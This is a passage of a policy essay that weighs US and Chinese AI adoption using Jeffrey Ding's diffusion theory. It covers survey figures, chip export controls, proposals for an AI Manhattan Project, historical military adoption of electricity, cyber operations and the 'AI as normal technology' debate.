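These figures are a poor measure of how deeply people use AI. CNNIC counts anyone who has used a generative AI product in the past six months as a user, according to China Innovation Watch's *China Gen-AI Market Insights April 2026* (2026). In the December 2025 figures, 76 per cent of users asked it questions, 47.8 per cent made or edited images and video, and 10.8 per cent generated code. Global Times' *China's generative AI user base exceeds 700 million in H1* (2026) gives identical shares for questions and images,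 which suggests CNNIC reused its earlier survey for this part of the new report.

The new report's one sign of heavier use is that people opened general AI assistants and office tools more than twice as often as a year earlier. In *AI Transition* (April 2026), the bank Citi still described chatbot adoption in China as "broad" but "shallow".

The research firm IDC reported that the share of Chinese industrial enterprises using AI and AI agents rose from 9.6 per cent in 2024 to 47.5 per cent in 2025. China Innovation Watch says such a large jump needs scrutiny, but it accepts that use is rising and concludes that Chinese factories are moving beyond trials faster than Western firms.

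The NDRC quoted the "2025" figure on 29 August 2025, three days after the State Council published AI Plus, so the figure cannot cover the whole year and the policy cannot have caused the increase. A change in what counts as AI could explain part of the increase. When the US Census Bureau widened its question, reported use in American manufacturing rose from about 5 to about 12 per cent, although the factories had hardly changed. If Chinese managers began to count an office chatbot as AI in 2025, reported use in China would have jumped in a similar way.

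More detailed evidence suggests that factories are at an early stage of adopting AI. CNNIC's breakdown of industrial AI gives 33 per cent for research and design, 32 per cent for management and only 24 per cent for production. In *China's AI growth continues, with adoption gradually shifting toward industrial applications*, a note by the consultancy Sinolytics, Zhu (2026) finds that AI is moving into core production but has so far mostly improved efficiency. Zhu identifies data and engineering as the main constraints, roughly as diffusion theory would predict.

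China also has official model factories, where AI covered more than 70 per cent of business activities in 2025. These show what the best Chinese factories can do, but they are a poor guide to the average one.

### Comparing the figures

| Figure | Who is in the count | What counts as use |
|---|---|---|
| US, 24.6% (October 2026) | Employers, each counted once | AI in any business function in the past two weeks |
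| US, 78% (November 2025) | Firms, weighted by employees | Any AI, according to executives |
| US, 41% (November 2025) | The workforce | Generative AI for work |
| US, 54.6% (November 2025) | Working-age adults | Generative AI for any purpose |
| China, over 50% (June 2026) | The whole population | Generative AI for any purpose |
| China, 47.5% (2025) | Industrial enterprises | AI or AI agents |

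Within one row, comparisons over time are fairly safe as long as the question stays the same. Comparisons between the countries are much harder.

China Innovation Watch concludes that China is behind the United States from rates of AI use that cover different age groups. The American rate at the end of 2025, 54.6 per cent, leaves out children and retired people, who use AI less, while the Chinese rate, 42.8 per cent, includes them. China has roughly 900 million people aged 18 to 64. If about 490 million of its 602 million AI users were in that age group, its rate was about the same as the American one.

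The difference in speed is easier to defend. China's rate rose by 25 percentage points during 2025, while the US rate rose by about 10 points in the year to November. The choice of age group probably doesn't explain all of that difference.

The 47.5 per cent figure for Chinese industrial enterprises could represent a large lead over American factories or none at all, depending on which American figure it is compared with. The figure for American manufacturing firms is 12 per cent, but Allen's data imply that about 40 per cent of manufacturing workers used generative AI for work in November 2025, the same season as the firm figure.

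Rankings of AI models by usage also do not show which country is spreading AI through its economy faster. *China's AI Users Top 700 Million as Adoption Rate Exceeds 50%* (Yicai Global, 2026) reports that Chinese models held all of the top six places on one such global ranking. But if an American start-up runs a Chinese model, it raises China's position in the ranking while spreading AI through the American economy.

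Data from AI companies have gaps as well. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in China, so their records contain almost no information about use there. Many Chinese models are open, so anyone can download the weights and run them privately. A hospital that runs DeepSeek on its own computers, for example, may not be counted in any usage data. The Wire China argues that adoption is lower in China than in the United States and that the top Chinese models have fewer regular users than the top American ones, but it acknowledges that private copies make use hard to measure.

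### The case that China leads

The argument that China leads in deploying AI is strongest for manufacturing. Klaassen and McDonald (2026), in *America is Running the Wrong AI Race*, an essay for the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, suggest that China "may already be years ahead". They say China has overtaken Germany and Japan in robots per worker and deploys more industrial robots than the rest of the world combined. It also has 18 fully automated port terminals and is building another 27.

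The number of robots per worker is the more useful comparison, because by their figures China has about 105 million manufacturing workers and the United States has 13 million. With eight times the workforce, China would have far more robots even if its typical factory were no more automated. Robots are also an imperfect measure of AI, since many use none and weld or lift by repeating a fixed sequence of movements. Still, a factory with robots has sensors, digital records and technicians, which make it easier to add AI later.

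Some of their other evidence is weak. They describe Tsinghua University's Agent Hospital as treating thousands of patients a day with 93 per cent accuracy, but the project began as a simulation in which both the doctors and the patients were AI programs. The 93 per cent was a score on medical exam questions. They also report that 260 hospitals use DeepSeek, which is less than 1 per cent of China's more than 38,000 hospitals.

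Cheap open models are a better argument. A business can download an open model, train it further on its own documents and keep those documents on its own computers. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission finds that Chinese laboratories also charge far less than foreign competitors, and that wide adoption helps them improve their models, which attracts more users. China Innovation Watch estimates that DeepSeek's V3.2 costs about a twenty-fifth as much to run as OpenAI's GPT-5.4. That difference could decide whether it is worthwhile for a firm to use AI to sort thousands of customer complaints a day.

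However, American firms can download the same models. Airbnb relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen for customer service, according to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*. By Ding's reasoning, a technology that rivals can copy so easily gives its inventor little advantage, whether the inventor is Chinese or American. China's open models should speed up adoption everywhere, though Chinese firms may benefit more because they cannot easily buy the American alternatives.

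State direction and public opinion may help China too. Klaassen and McDonald cite a 2025 poll in which 72 per cent of people in China said they trusted AI, compared with 32 per cent in the United States. Trust probably makes people more willing to try AI at work, but it is not evidence that they use AI well.

### The case for the United States

The American advantage is clearest in computing power. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) concludes that the United States has a meaningful overall lead, but a narrower and more fragile one than most people assume. The bank describes China's strategy as deploying AI at scale and the American strategy as betting on frontier AI. This fairly describes what the two governments emphasise, but American firms have been adopting AI quickly without much direction from Washington.

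American companies have adopted AI mostly in services. Finance and professional services had the highest adoption rates among the large industries that Allen examined, and they also produce the most output per employee among the large service industries. Services make up most of the American economy, so heavy use there could matter more than heavy use in factories. China's economy depends much more on manufacturing. Each country seems to be adopting AI first where its economy is already strong, and both would have to extend it to other industries to achieve breadth in Ding's sense.

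Business software is another likely American strength. A firm that keeps its accounts, stock and customer records in modern software can often add AI by paying for an extra feature, while a firm that uses paper or scattered spreadsheets has to organise its data first. An Asia Times essay that otherwise praises China's approach says American AI systems often come with mature cloud and business support. This fits the older evidence that Chinese businesses had been slow to adopt cloud computing. Neither the Stimson essay nor the Brookings one gives figures on cloud or business software, so their case for China omits an important part of the comparison.

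The evidence on skills is the most limited. JPMorganChase says China has many skilled AI engineers, and several Chinese laboratories probably could not have been built without them. But people who can make AI work in a shoe factory matter more in diffusion theory than people who can build a leading model, and Zhu's finding about engineering suggests that China is short of them. The United States may be too, since 77 per cent of the small business owners in the Goldman Sachs survey said that more training and resources would help. American computer science students did much better in the earlier exam results, but they took the exam before chatbots changed what a programmer needs to know.

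### Ding's current view

Klaassen and McDonald use Ding's theory to argue that China may be ahead, which is not what Ding concluded from it. His recent public statements focus more on the theory than on who is winning. In a January 2026 interview with the *South China Morning Post*, reposted in Climateer Invest's *China vs. USA* (2026), he argued that a decades-long "diffusion marathon", in which AI gradually becomes part of an economy, would decide the contest. A month earlier, in Good Authority's *Who will win the AI race?* (2025), he had similarly argued that implementation matters more than innovation.

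In the Sinica Podcast episode *Is China Gaining Ground in Technology Diffusion?*, the host asked Ding whether China's technology companies and its new enthusiasm for open source might be closing its deficit in technology diffusion, and how he might revise the chapter on China in a second edition of his book. They discussed China's open-source push separately from its successes in spreading technologies that are not general-purpose, a distinction Ding also made about electric vehicles.

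He does not appear to have withdrawn the claim of a diffusion deficit or replaced the 2020 index figures behind it. If the contest takes decades, the theory allows for a deficit in 2020 to disappear later, and a Chinese lead in 2026 would also be weak evidence of the final outcome.

### Do official targets lead to real use?

Targets work best when officials can measure the thing they want. Soviet planners rewarded managers for tonnes of steel, so managers produced more steel instead of adopting better methods. A target for the "penetration" of smart devices and agents has a similar weakness, because a city can meet it by counting loosely or buying equipment that nobody needs.

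CNNIC's own report uses a broad definition of smart devices. It found that 38.7 per cent of Chinese internet users had bought one online in the previous six months, and its category of smart wearables includes wireless earphones. The report is not the official measure of progress on AI Plus, but if officials adopt similar definitions, China could meet its 2027 target without much change in how people work.

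Liuzhou's investment in UBTECH has similar risks. The city can report it as progress whether or not the robots are any good at making cars. But the investment might also be useful, because early robots are expensive and unreliable, and their makers need real factories to find the faults. Private buyers may not want to pay for that. The State Council's instruction to tolerate failed trials makes sense for the same reason, as long as local governments stop paying for projects that keep failing.

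Competition among firms gives China a protection against nominal compliance that the Soviet Union lacked. A manufacturer that spends its own money on AI will want lower costs or better products in return. Private firms also seem to supply most of the AI. Chinese regulators had registered more than 1,177 generative AI services by early 2026, and Harvard's D3 says that state-linked organisations accounted for nearly a quarter of them. Nominal compliance is most likely in state-owned firms and local agencies, because they have to please the officials who set the targets.

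Firms' behavior after a subsidy ends would be better evidence. If they renew their contracts, train more staff and redesign their work around AI, the policy has probably produced real use. The number of pilot projects or registered services cannot show this. American figures have the same problem to a lesser degree, since a business that used a chatbot only once in a two-week period to write an advertisement may count as an AI user.

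Singer argues in *How China's AI diffusion plan could backfire* that putting AI into every part of society could produce huge growth but also speed up social unrest. The State Council seems aware of the risk, since it wants officials to use AI to assess threats to employment and to steer innovation towards fields that create jobs. If many workers lost their jobs anyway, local governments might slow adoption despite the targets.

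### Why chip shortages limit everyday use

American restrictions on chip sales to China can limit the use of AI as well as the training of advanced models, because a model needs chips whenever someone uses it. It produces an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token takes billions of calculations. If a country has too few chips, its AI companies have to charge more, respond more slowly, limit use or offer smaller models.

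How much this matters depends on the kind of use. The rated computing capacity needed is

tokens per day × operations per token / (86,400 × share of rated speed achieved)

where 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day. Suppose an efficient model needs 75 billion operations per token and chips achieve a tenth of their rated speed. If 700 million people each use 10,000 tokens a day for conversation, they need about 61 exaflops, an exaflop being a billion billion operations per second. If 100 million workers each have an agent that processes 2 million tokens a day, the agents need about 1,740 exaflops.

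Wang gives China's total AI computing capacity as 2,185 exaflops in June 2026. With these invented numbers, conversation would use about 3 per cent of that and the agents about four fifths, leaving little for training new models. The real amounts could easily be several times higher or lower. For instance, agents often reread the same text, which takes much less computation if the system stores its earlier calculations. But agents would still need far more computing power than chat, and they are part of what AI Plus is meant to spread. China probably has enough chips to give everyone a chatbot, but it may struggle to give every office worker a capable agent.

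The shortage should matter less in factories. A camera system that checks phone cases for scratches can run a small model on a cheap chip beside the production line. Manufacturing, China's strongest sector for AI deployment, is therefore one of the least exposed to the restrictions. The professional services in which American firms lead are likely to need more computing power per worker.

Chinese chips are improving but remain behind. In July 2026, practitioners told the Asia Society that Huawei's AI chips were roughly two generations behind the leading international ones (*Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*). Companies still trained the most advanced Chinese models largely on foreign chips, which they accessed through partners abroad. Adapting software to Chinese chips also takes a lot of engineering work, which leaves fewer engineers to help other industries adopt AI, so a shortage of chips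 can worsen a shortage of skills.

Chinese companies have responded by making models that need less computing hardware. One method, called quantization, stores the numbers inside a model less precisely, like rounding prices to the nearest dollar. According to Brookings, Alibaba's version can halve the memory a model needs without worsening its performance. These savings help everyday use because the same chips can serve more people.

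China's supply of computing power is also growing. Its AI computing capacity rose by 177 per cent in the year to June 2026, and it now has a cluster of 100,000 AI chips made entirely with domestic technology. Domestic chips took about 41 per cent of the Chinese AI chip market in 2025, according to Asia Times, whereas Nvidia once had 90 per cent or more. The Chinese government is responsible for some of the remaining shortage, because it limited imports of Nvidia's H200 chip to protect domestic chipmakers after Washington relaxed its controls on the chip. The limits may eventually make China more self-sufficient, but until domestic chips catch up, Chinese firms that want to use AI heavily will have less computing power than they could have bought.

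## What does the theory imply for an AI Manhattan Project?

In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended a Manhattan Project-like programme for AGI, with priority for its suppliers. Diffusion theory gives good economic reasons to allocate scarce chips differently. It is a less certain guide to military power, which many supporters of a megaproject care about more.

### The case against a megaproject

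A megaproject would spend most of its money on reaching a new technology sooner. Ding argues that past leaders gained least at this stage, because rivals soon obtained the same machines.

An invented example, using the same S-shaped curve as before (with r = 0.3), compares this with paying for wider use. Suppose that AI raises productivity by 30 per cent wherever firms adopt it, that adoption will eventually cover half the economy, and that it gets halfway there in year 15. A megaproject brings the whole curve forward by two years. A training programme leaves the timing alone but raises the ceiling to 60 per cent of the economy. The productivity gains are:

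| Year | No new policy | Megaproject | Training programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.7% | 4.3% | 3.3% |
| 15 | 7.5% | 9.7% | 9.0% |
| 20 | 12.3% | 13.4% | 14.7% |
| 30 | 14.8% | 14.9% | 17.8% |

The megaproject stays ahead until about year 17. By year 30 the head start is worth less than a tenth of a percentage point. The comparison assumes that both policies work, that they cost the same and that starting early does not widen adoption. Supporters of frontier research reject the last assumption.

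A megaproject could also slow adoption by diverting resources that adopters need. *Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021), a study of how electricity changed warfare, describes a precedent. During the First World War, the American government restricted civilian uses of electricity in important industrial centres so that war industries could have more. A top priority rating for an AGI project might similarly limit the computing power that hospitals and manufacturers can rent.

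The worry that the project would draw talent away from other industries is weaker. Aschenbrenner imagines a core team of a few hundred researchers, most of whom would not otherwise be helping ordinary businesses adopt software. But a project costing trillions of dollars would also need many electricians, data-centre engineers and programmers, and other industries compete for those workers.

Opponents also worry that an American project would provoke the Chinese project its supporters fear. Mateusz, a researcher who wrote for Convergence Analysis, thinks the Chinese leadership is mostly interested in particular applications of AI. He cites the journalist Garrison Lovely, who complained that the Commission gave no evidence of a Chinese plan to gain a decisive advantage through AGI. Advocates of racing usually reply that China will race whatever the United States does.

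The original Manhattan Project began out of fear of a German bomb. By the end of 1944, American investigators had concluded that Germany was nowhere near having one, but the project continued at the same pace. The Diff, a newsletter on business and technology, draws on a history by Brian Potter to explain that officials did not want to have spent unprecedented sums on something that contributed nothing to the war. An AI project might be just as hard to stop if the Chinese threat turned out to be smaller than expected.

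The objection that an AI Manhattan Project would lead China to start its own does not depend on diffusion theory. If megaprojects bring little economic gain, a Chinese copy would mostly waste China's money. But two competing projects would be dangerous because each side could rush its safety work or consider attacking the other before the other finishes. That would be a reason to avoid them even if Ding were wrong about productivity.

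### Ding's alternatives and current American policy

Ding testified to the Commission in 2023 that keeping the status quo is sometimes a defensible policy, because even popular interventions in technology can backfire. He asked Congress to revive the Office of Technology Assessment, which operated from 1972 to 1995, to get more balanced assessments of China. For AI, he recommended more support for community colleges, applied technology centres, and field services for small businesses. A field service might send an engineer to a foundry that cannot afford to employ one, to see whether a camera system could inspect its castings. He has also argued against turning away Chinese students.

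Washington has adopted some of this agenda, though it talks about AI very differently. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) opens with President Trump's call for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". But the full text (archived as AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025) identifies the bottleneck as the "limited and slow adoption of AI", particularly in large, established organisations.

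To speed up adoption, the plan proposes AI Centers of Excellence, where companies and researchers could test AI tools with the cooperation of regulators and share the results. It also calls for national standards in fields such as health care and agriculture, and for measuring how much AI raises productivity at realistic tasks. One agency would encourage small and medium-sized businesses to use open models. Others would add AI skills to vocational courses and apprenticeships.

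These are sensible measures by Ding's standards, but they would probably do more for firms that already have engineers, because a test centre is useful to a company with a tool to test. The plan's sections on adoption and workers propose nothing like a field service for small firms, and most of the training measures redirect existing programmes. The White House blames slow adoption on distrust, complex regulation and a lack of standards, whereas Ding puts skills first.

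The plan tells the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to compare how widely American, competing and hostile security establishments use AI, as a way of assessing China. This is a better comparison than patent counts. However, the agencies would be judging their own rivals, largely in secret, whereas the Office of Technology Assessment published its reports and answered to Congress.

Policy on foreign talent has mostly gone against Ding's advice. In May 2025 the State Department said it would "aggressively revoke" the visas of some Chinese students, although President Trump later said he would welcome 600,000 of them. In September 2025 he imposed a $100,000 fee on many new petitions for the H-1B visa, which American technology firms use to hire foreign graduates.

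The Genesis Mission, which Trump launched that November, sounds much more like a megaproject. His order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), calls for an effort comparable to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. *Trump Administration Launches 'Genesis Mission' to Boost Science through AI* (McKenzie, 2025) reported that officials also compared its scale to the Apollo programme.

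But the order does not mention AGI. It directs the Department of Energy to combine government supercomputers, scientific data and AI models in one platform, and to apply it to at least 20 problems in fields such as fusion, critical materials and advanced manufacturing. The department had 270 days, until late August 2026, to try to demonstrate the platform on one of these problems. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025) gives the aim as doubling the productivity and impact of American science.

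The mission therefore spreads AI through only one sector, research, where the United States is already strong. It could help other industries later, and the order provides for fellowships, internships and apprenticeships in the use of AI for science, but this falls far short of a programme for ordinary engineers. An executive order also can't provide new money, and this one repeatedly makes its measures subject to congressional appropriations.

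### Could frontier research speed up adoption?

Ding's own testimony offers some support for frontier research. He told the Commission that the country that pioneers a method has a first-mover advantage in adopting it widely. Foreigners may struggle to absorb the method because part of the knowledge is tacit, so people learn it by working with the technology and cannot easily write it down. An engineer who leaves a leading AI laboratory to advise banks or hospitals brings that knowledge to them.

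Frontier research may also raise the ceiling on adoption, because a more capable model can do more kinds of work. In the example above, the megaproject would match the training programme in year 30 if it started two years early and also raised the ceiling from 50 to almost 60 per cent. A smaller rise would still narrow the gap. Some of the spending also serves both research and adoption, since a data centre that trains a model can later run it for customers.

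This reply is a strong defense of companies that sell access to their best models, but a weaker defense of a secret national project, because the more the government does to keep a model from China, the harder it becomes for American businesses, such as a shoe factory in Ohio, to use it.

The transistor shows that state support can work when the results are shared. The US Army helped to develop it, as Ding and Dafoe acknowledge, but Bell Labs had invented it, and AT&T, the parent company of Bell Labs, began licensing it to other firms in 1952. An American AI project could do something similar by releasing its models to industry, but it would then give up much of the secrecy that Aschenbrenner considers essential.

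### The bomb and the dynamo

Supporters of a megaproject can also answer that they want military advantage and regard faster growth as a bonus. Ding's claim does not rule this out, since he limits it to economic growth.

The atomic bomb is the best precedent for supporters of an AI Manhattan Project. The original project cost about $2 billion and employed around 130,000 people at its peak, but a single bomber group of fewer than 2,000 people dropped both bombs in August 1945. The rest of the army did not have to retrain or reorganise. Ding and Dafoe agree that nuclear fission had a narrow set of military uses, however large its effect on strategy. A country that needs only a few copies of a special-purpose weapon can gain from inventing it first, even if the technology does not spread through its economy.

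Even the atomic bomb depended on a broad industrial base, since the B-29 bomber that carried it cost more to develop and build than the bomb did. The bomb also gave the United States a shorter and less useful advantage than Americans had hoped. The American monopoly lasted only four years, as Graylin points out in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, and the Soviet Union still blockaded West Berlin during that time.

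AI is less suited to a Manhattan Project than the atomic bomb was. According to Interconnects' *AI researchers' challenges*, physicists knew what a bomb had to do as soon as they learned that atoms could be split, but the end goals of AI are much vaguer. A government could fund "AGI" for years without deciding what the armed forces would do with it.

Electricity changed armed forces through many separate improvements. Ding and Dafoe describe searchlights that guarded forts at night, telegraphs that coordinated mass armies, and electric controls that fired all of a battleship's guns together. Most of these took a long time to spread. By 1914, four decades after the British navy first fired guns electrically, only about half the ships in its battlefleet could fire their guns together this way. The US Navy took about fifteen years to make radio a normal part of its operations, partly because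 senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority aboard ship.

People at the time were poor at predicting which uses of electricity would matter. A 1911 magazine article described waves of electricity that would destroy everything across hundreds of miles by 1950. Bradley Fiske, an American naval officer who did more than most to electrify the fleet, wrote in 1904 that radio had no military use.

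Some of the biggest effects came through factories. Electric power helped manufacturers mass-produce weapons, and Britain, which had 154 military aircraft in 1914, was building about 30,000 a year by the end of the war. Ding and Dafoe cite research on battles and wars between 1898 and 1987 which found that countries with more productive economies fought more effectively. If that holds for AI, policies that spread it through civilian industry would strengthen the armed forces as well.

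Ding and Dafoe argue that electricity favoured armed forces that could draw on a strong civilian electrical industry. Russia is their main example of a country that lacked one. Its electric mines were so good that Japan sent a delegation to study them in 1877, and its armed forces jammed Japanese radio in 1904. But Russia had no leading electrical companies and too few skilled people. At the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914, one of the two main Russian armies had only 25 telephones. The Germans could read detailed Russian orders and captured 100,000 men.

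Russia did much better with submarines, which required a small group of specialists, than with electricity. It had 18 diesel-electric boats before the war, and some were as good as any in the world. Ding and Dafoe conclude that general poverty or conservative officers cannot fully explain its failure with electricity. For AI, they would rather armed forces had ties to a wide base of engineers than to a few star researchers. They add that if AI follows electricity's timetable, its largest military effects might not arrive until around the 2050s.

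The comparison of Russia and Britain is helpful, but it is only one case, as Ding and Dafoe acknowledge. A bigger problem is that a technology can spread slowly on average and still have a few very important early uses. Their own example of British codebreaking shows this. In 1917, while much of the British army still sent messages by runner and pigeon, a small staff in London read the Zimmermann telegram, in which Germany offered Mexico an alliance. The telegram's publication helped bring the United States into the war.

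### Why armed forces adopt at different speeds

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who studies military innovation, argues that adopting an innovation takes money and what he calls organisational capital, roughly an armed force's capacity to change its training, structure and priorities. Nuclear weapons are very expensive but need comparatively little reorganisation. Aircraft carriers are also expensive, but they need much more reorganisation because a navy must learn to run an airfield at sea, so few countries have used them well.

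Ding and Dafoe accept that this explains the spread of particular inventions, but they think it misses that an armed force adopts a general-purpose technology in dozens of forms with different requirements. An air force might have the money for AI-guided drones but lack the patience to reorganise its supply depots around AI forecasts. A strong civilian industry would help it with both.

Horowitz has suggested that AI could narrow the military gap between countries, because algorithms from commercial companies would reach many armed forces quickly. Cheap commercial drones show how this can happen. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) report in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* that drone attacks by Mexican cartels rose from 5 in 2020 to 260 in the first half of 2023. Ding and Dafoe answer that having a technology is different from using it throughout an organisation, so weaker armed forces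 will not necessarily catch up.

A megaproject looks like a poor investment on either view. If Horowitz's levelling scenario is right, the lead it produces will not last, and if Ding and Dafoe are right, that lead does little for a military that cannot absorb the technology. But a megaproject makes more sense in other cases Horowitz considered, in which AI would not have this levelling effect. The most important military uses might come only from military research, or computing might cost so much that only the richest countries could afford the best systems.

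There is some evidence that absorbing AI is the harder task. Graylin writes that certifying a model for the Pentagon's secret networks can take more than a year. He cites reports that American officers used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then 20 months old, to plan recent operations in Iran. A lead of a few months at the frontier would not have helped those planners. But 20 months is short compared with the 15 years the US Navy took to absorb radio.

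Graylin believes Chinese agencies face much shorter delays, though he gives no figures. Ding disagrees with the wider assumption that China is better at turning civilian technology to military use. In a working paper, he compares how the two countries' civilian and defence industries share research, know-how, infrastructure and finance, and finds China well behind.

### Cyber operations

Cyber operations are the part of warfare in which AI most resembles the atomic bomb. A small team can immediately use a model that finds unknown software flaws, without any changes in the rest of the armed forces, and can run as many copies as its computers can handle.

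This prospect became more concrete in 2026 with Mythos, an Anthropic model known for its skill at finding such flaws. In a paper that May, Anthropic warned that a government controlling a new model could put some military capabilities, including the discovery of software vulnerabilities, into the field "in weeks, not years". Ding disputes this in *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, an issue of his newsletter ChinAI, where he argues that general-purpose technologies do not spread through armed forces that quickly. Anthropic's paper cites a discussion of the war in Ukraine, where the cycle of developing and testing weapons has shrunk to weeks. Ding replies that there is a lot of evidence of hype about AI in drones.

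Ding is persuasive about drone swarms, which need factories, trained crews and new tactics. His historical argument is less convincing for software vulnerabilities, because a cyber unit can use one long before AI has spread through the army. He sees "some validity" in the worry that Chinese law might require a laboratory to tell the government about vulnerabilities its model finds, although he thinks the law is ambiguous.

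Cyber operations are less like the bomb once an attack begins. To shut down a power station at a chosen moment, attackers have to find a flaw, learn how that station works, and stay hidden until then. Each flaw loses much of its value once the owner fixes it. The lead in models can also be short. Graylin says that by spring 2026, OpenAI's publicly available GPT-5.5 had matched Mythos in new tests of cyber skills.

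Defence depends much more on diffusion, so the United States could have the world's best model and still be easy to attack. The browser maker Mozilla worked with Anthropic to look for flaws in its software, and Ding notes that many of Mozilla's systems were fairly well protected. He doubts that AI will help attackers more than defenders. But Mozilla has specialists who can fix the flaws a model finds, while a rural hospital with old software and one technician may learn of a flaw and be unable to fix it for months.

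A focused programme would therefore make sense in this field. The government could pay for early access to frontier models, protect those models from theft, and help the owners of water, power and hospital systems repair their software. It could do this with existing companies, without trying to build AGI itself.

### Are chip controls a frontier policy?

The Action Plan also aims to deny China advanced chips. According to FedTech (2025), the administration wants stronger export controls and would use location features in the chips to check that they are not operating in countries of concern. The controls seem meant to keep the United States ahead at the frontier, because training the largest models takes enormous numbers of chips. They also slow adoption in China, which needs chips to run AI systems in its offices and hospitals. If Ding's theory is right, the effect on adoption matters more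 for economic power.

Ding and Dafoe describe how losing access to foreign equipment did lasting harm to Russia. It bought high-voltage transformers and measuring instruments abroad, and when the First World War cut off its imports, Russian industry could not make this equipment, even with government support. China is in a much stronger position because it has its own chip designers, a large electronics industry and a government determined to replace American suppliers.

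As a rough guide, if the controls delay Chinese adoption by two years in the invented example, their effect is the reverse of the megaproject's, and the damage is noticeable for a decade or two but almost gone by year 30. They would reduce China's economic power for longer only if they lowered the ceiling on Chinese adoption, for instance by keeping computing too expensive for whole industries.

Ding makes a similar argument in ChinAI. If AI takes at least a decade to affect national power, the controls have smaller benefits and larger side effects, because China has time to develop its own chips and build supply chains that future controls cannot reach. He adds that tighter controls make it harder to cooperate with China on AI safety, though he accepts that they could still be worthwhile.

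Graylin would limit the controls to military uses and threats such as biological weapons. This is hard to do with chips, since the same processor can plan an air raid or answer customers' questions. He also concedes that controls could give the United States more time in a war. That is probably the best argument for them, and it depends more on when a conflict might come than on how economies grow. Diffusion theory suggests that a temporary shortage in China is much less valuable than a permanent one, but it does not show that the controls will fail.

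### The "diffusion race"

Diffusion theory began as an objection to racing, but people now use it to promote a race to deploy AI. The *South China Morning Post* interview that Climateer Invest reposted calls diffusion "the secret to victory in the AI race". The bank UBS introduces Ding to investors in much the same terms. Graylin calls diffusion the "key metric" and warns that China is deploying "good enough" AI on a huge scale while American companies chase AGI. Readers could easily conclude from these claims that the United States must deploy AI faster because China is winning.

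Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, instead treats China's supposed strength in using AI as a reason to win at the frontier. Ding quotes him as writing in 2025 that, even if the United States and China had equally good AI, China could probably direct more talent and money to its military uses. Amodei therefore supports chip controls to keep China's models behind.

Ding rejects the premise that China is better at adopting AI, pointing out that China has giant cloud companies but its businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate. Even if the premise were true, his theory would not support an American Manhattan Project. A short American lead in models would give little protection, because China would get similar models soon afterwards and use them more.

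The theory does support some concern about China's progress. Ding studies how one great power overtakes another, so relative adoption matters to him. Economic strength can also fund other kinds of power. *GPTs and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers*, his interview with Schneider and Hauser (2023), opens by calling it "the most fungible and transferable currency". Ding also talks about a marathon with a winner, which encourages people to think of a race.

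But the theory doesn't justify the kind of hurry that a race to a decisive weapon would. A Chinese factory that adopts AI does not stop an American one from doing the same, and may even sell it cheaper parts. An early lead in adoption is weak evidence of the final result, and colleges need years to train engineers even if the government wants them sooner. Most of Ding's recommendations would be worth following even without competition from China.

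A race to deploy AI could also slow its adoption. The Action Plan lists distrust of AI and the lack of clear risk standards among the reasons sectors such as health care adopt it slowly. If that is right, a hospital that rushes a diagnostic system into use and harms patients could deter other hospitals from adopting AI, so testing the system properly first may help AI to spread.

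## Does AI still need decades and many skilled people to spread?

Diffusion theory makes two assumptions based on earlier technologies. The first is that decades pass between an invention and its main economic effect, as happened with electricity. The second is that people who can apply the technology are scarce, so the country that trains more of them pulls ahead. Ding made both assumptions about AI in a 2024 podcast interview, The New Bazaar's *AI and the Global Battle for Tech Supremacy*, where he said AI would take "multiple decades" to have a significant effect on the economy. Both assumptions may apply less to AI than to electricity, because an AI agent can write some of the software that a firm needs in order to use AI, whereas a dynamo could not redesign a factory.

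### Why Narayanan and Kapoor expect decades

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have made the fullest case for a long delay. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet, which they call "normal" despite their enormous effects. They think AI will transform the economy over decades, even if the models keep improving quickly.

Their argument depends on separating methods, applications and adoption. In law, for example, a language model is a method. A research tool that uses the model to find relevant cases is an application. Adoption begins when lawyers use the tool, and it goes much further if firms change what they charge for and whom they hire. Narayanan's slides for a World Bank talk, also called *AI as Normal Technology*, split adoption into two stages and give each stage its own speed limits:

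| Stage | Example | How to measure it | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd into the same ideas |
| Applications | An AI code editor | Studies of how much it helps users | Turning a capable model into a reliable product |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning curves, safety |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators | Changes to organisations, laws and norms |

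Even rare mistakes are a serious obstacle to using AI agents for long tasks. An agent that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time will complete a 50-step task without a mistake only about 61 per cent of the time, if its mistakes are independent. Someone then has to check all the work, because nobody knows in advance which tasks went wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor later helped write a paper proposing that developers measure the reliability of agents separately from their accuracy, according to the Berkman Klein Center (2026) at Harvard.

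A better model may solve that problem, but it can't rewrite the law or reorganise a hospital. Narayanan and Kapoor's follow-up essay, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), gives the example of air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks. They also find that AI often speeds up a part of the job that earlier software had already made fast, so it wasn't holding up the rest. Some gains also cancel out. If lawyers on both sides of a case can draft twice as many motions, the court has more to read and the clients may be no better off.

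I have more doubts about how anyone could test the thesis.

Narayanan and Kapoor write that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about their thesis, because it concerns the speed of AI's effects, not the speed of technical progress. But someone who expects sudden change later would also predict slow effects in the first few years. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, objects that a gradual start does not show that AI will keep behaving like earlier technologies. Narayanan and Kapoor also name Ding among their influences, so their agreement with him is not independent support. They concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself.

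### Paying first and gaining later

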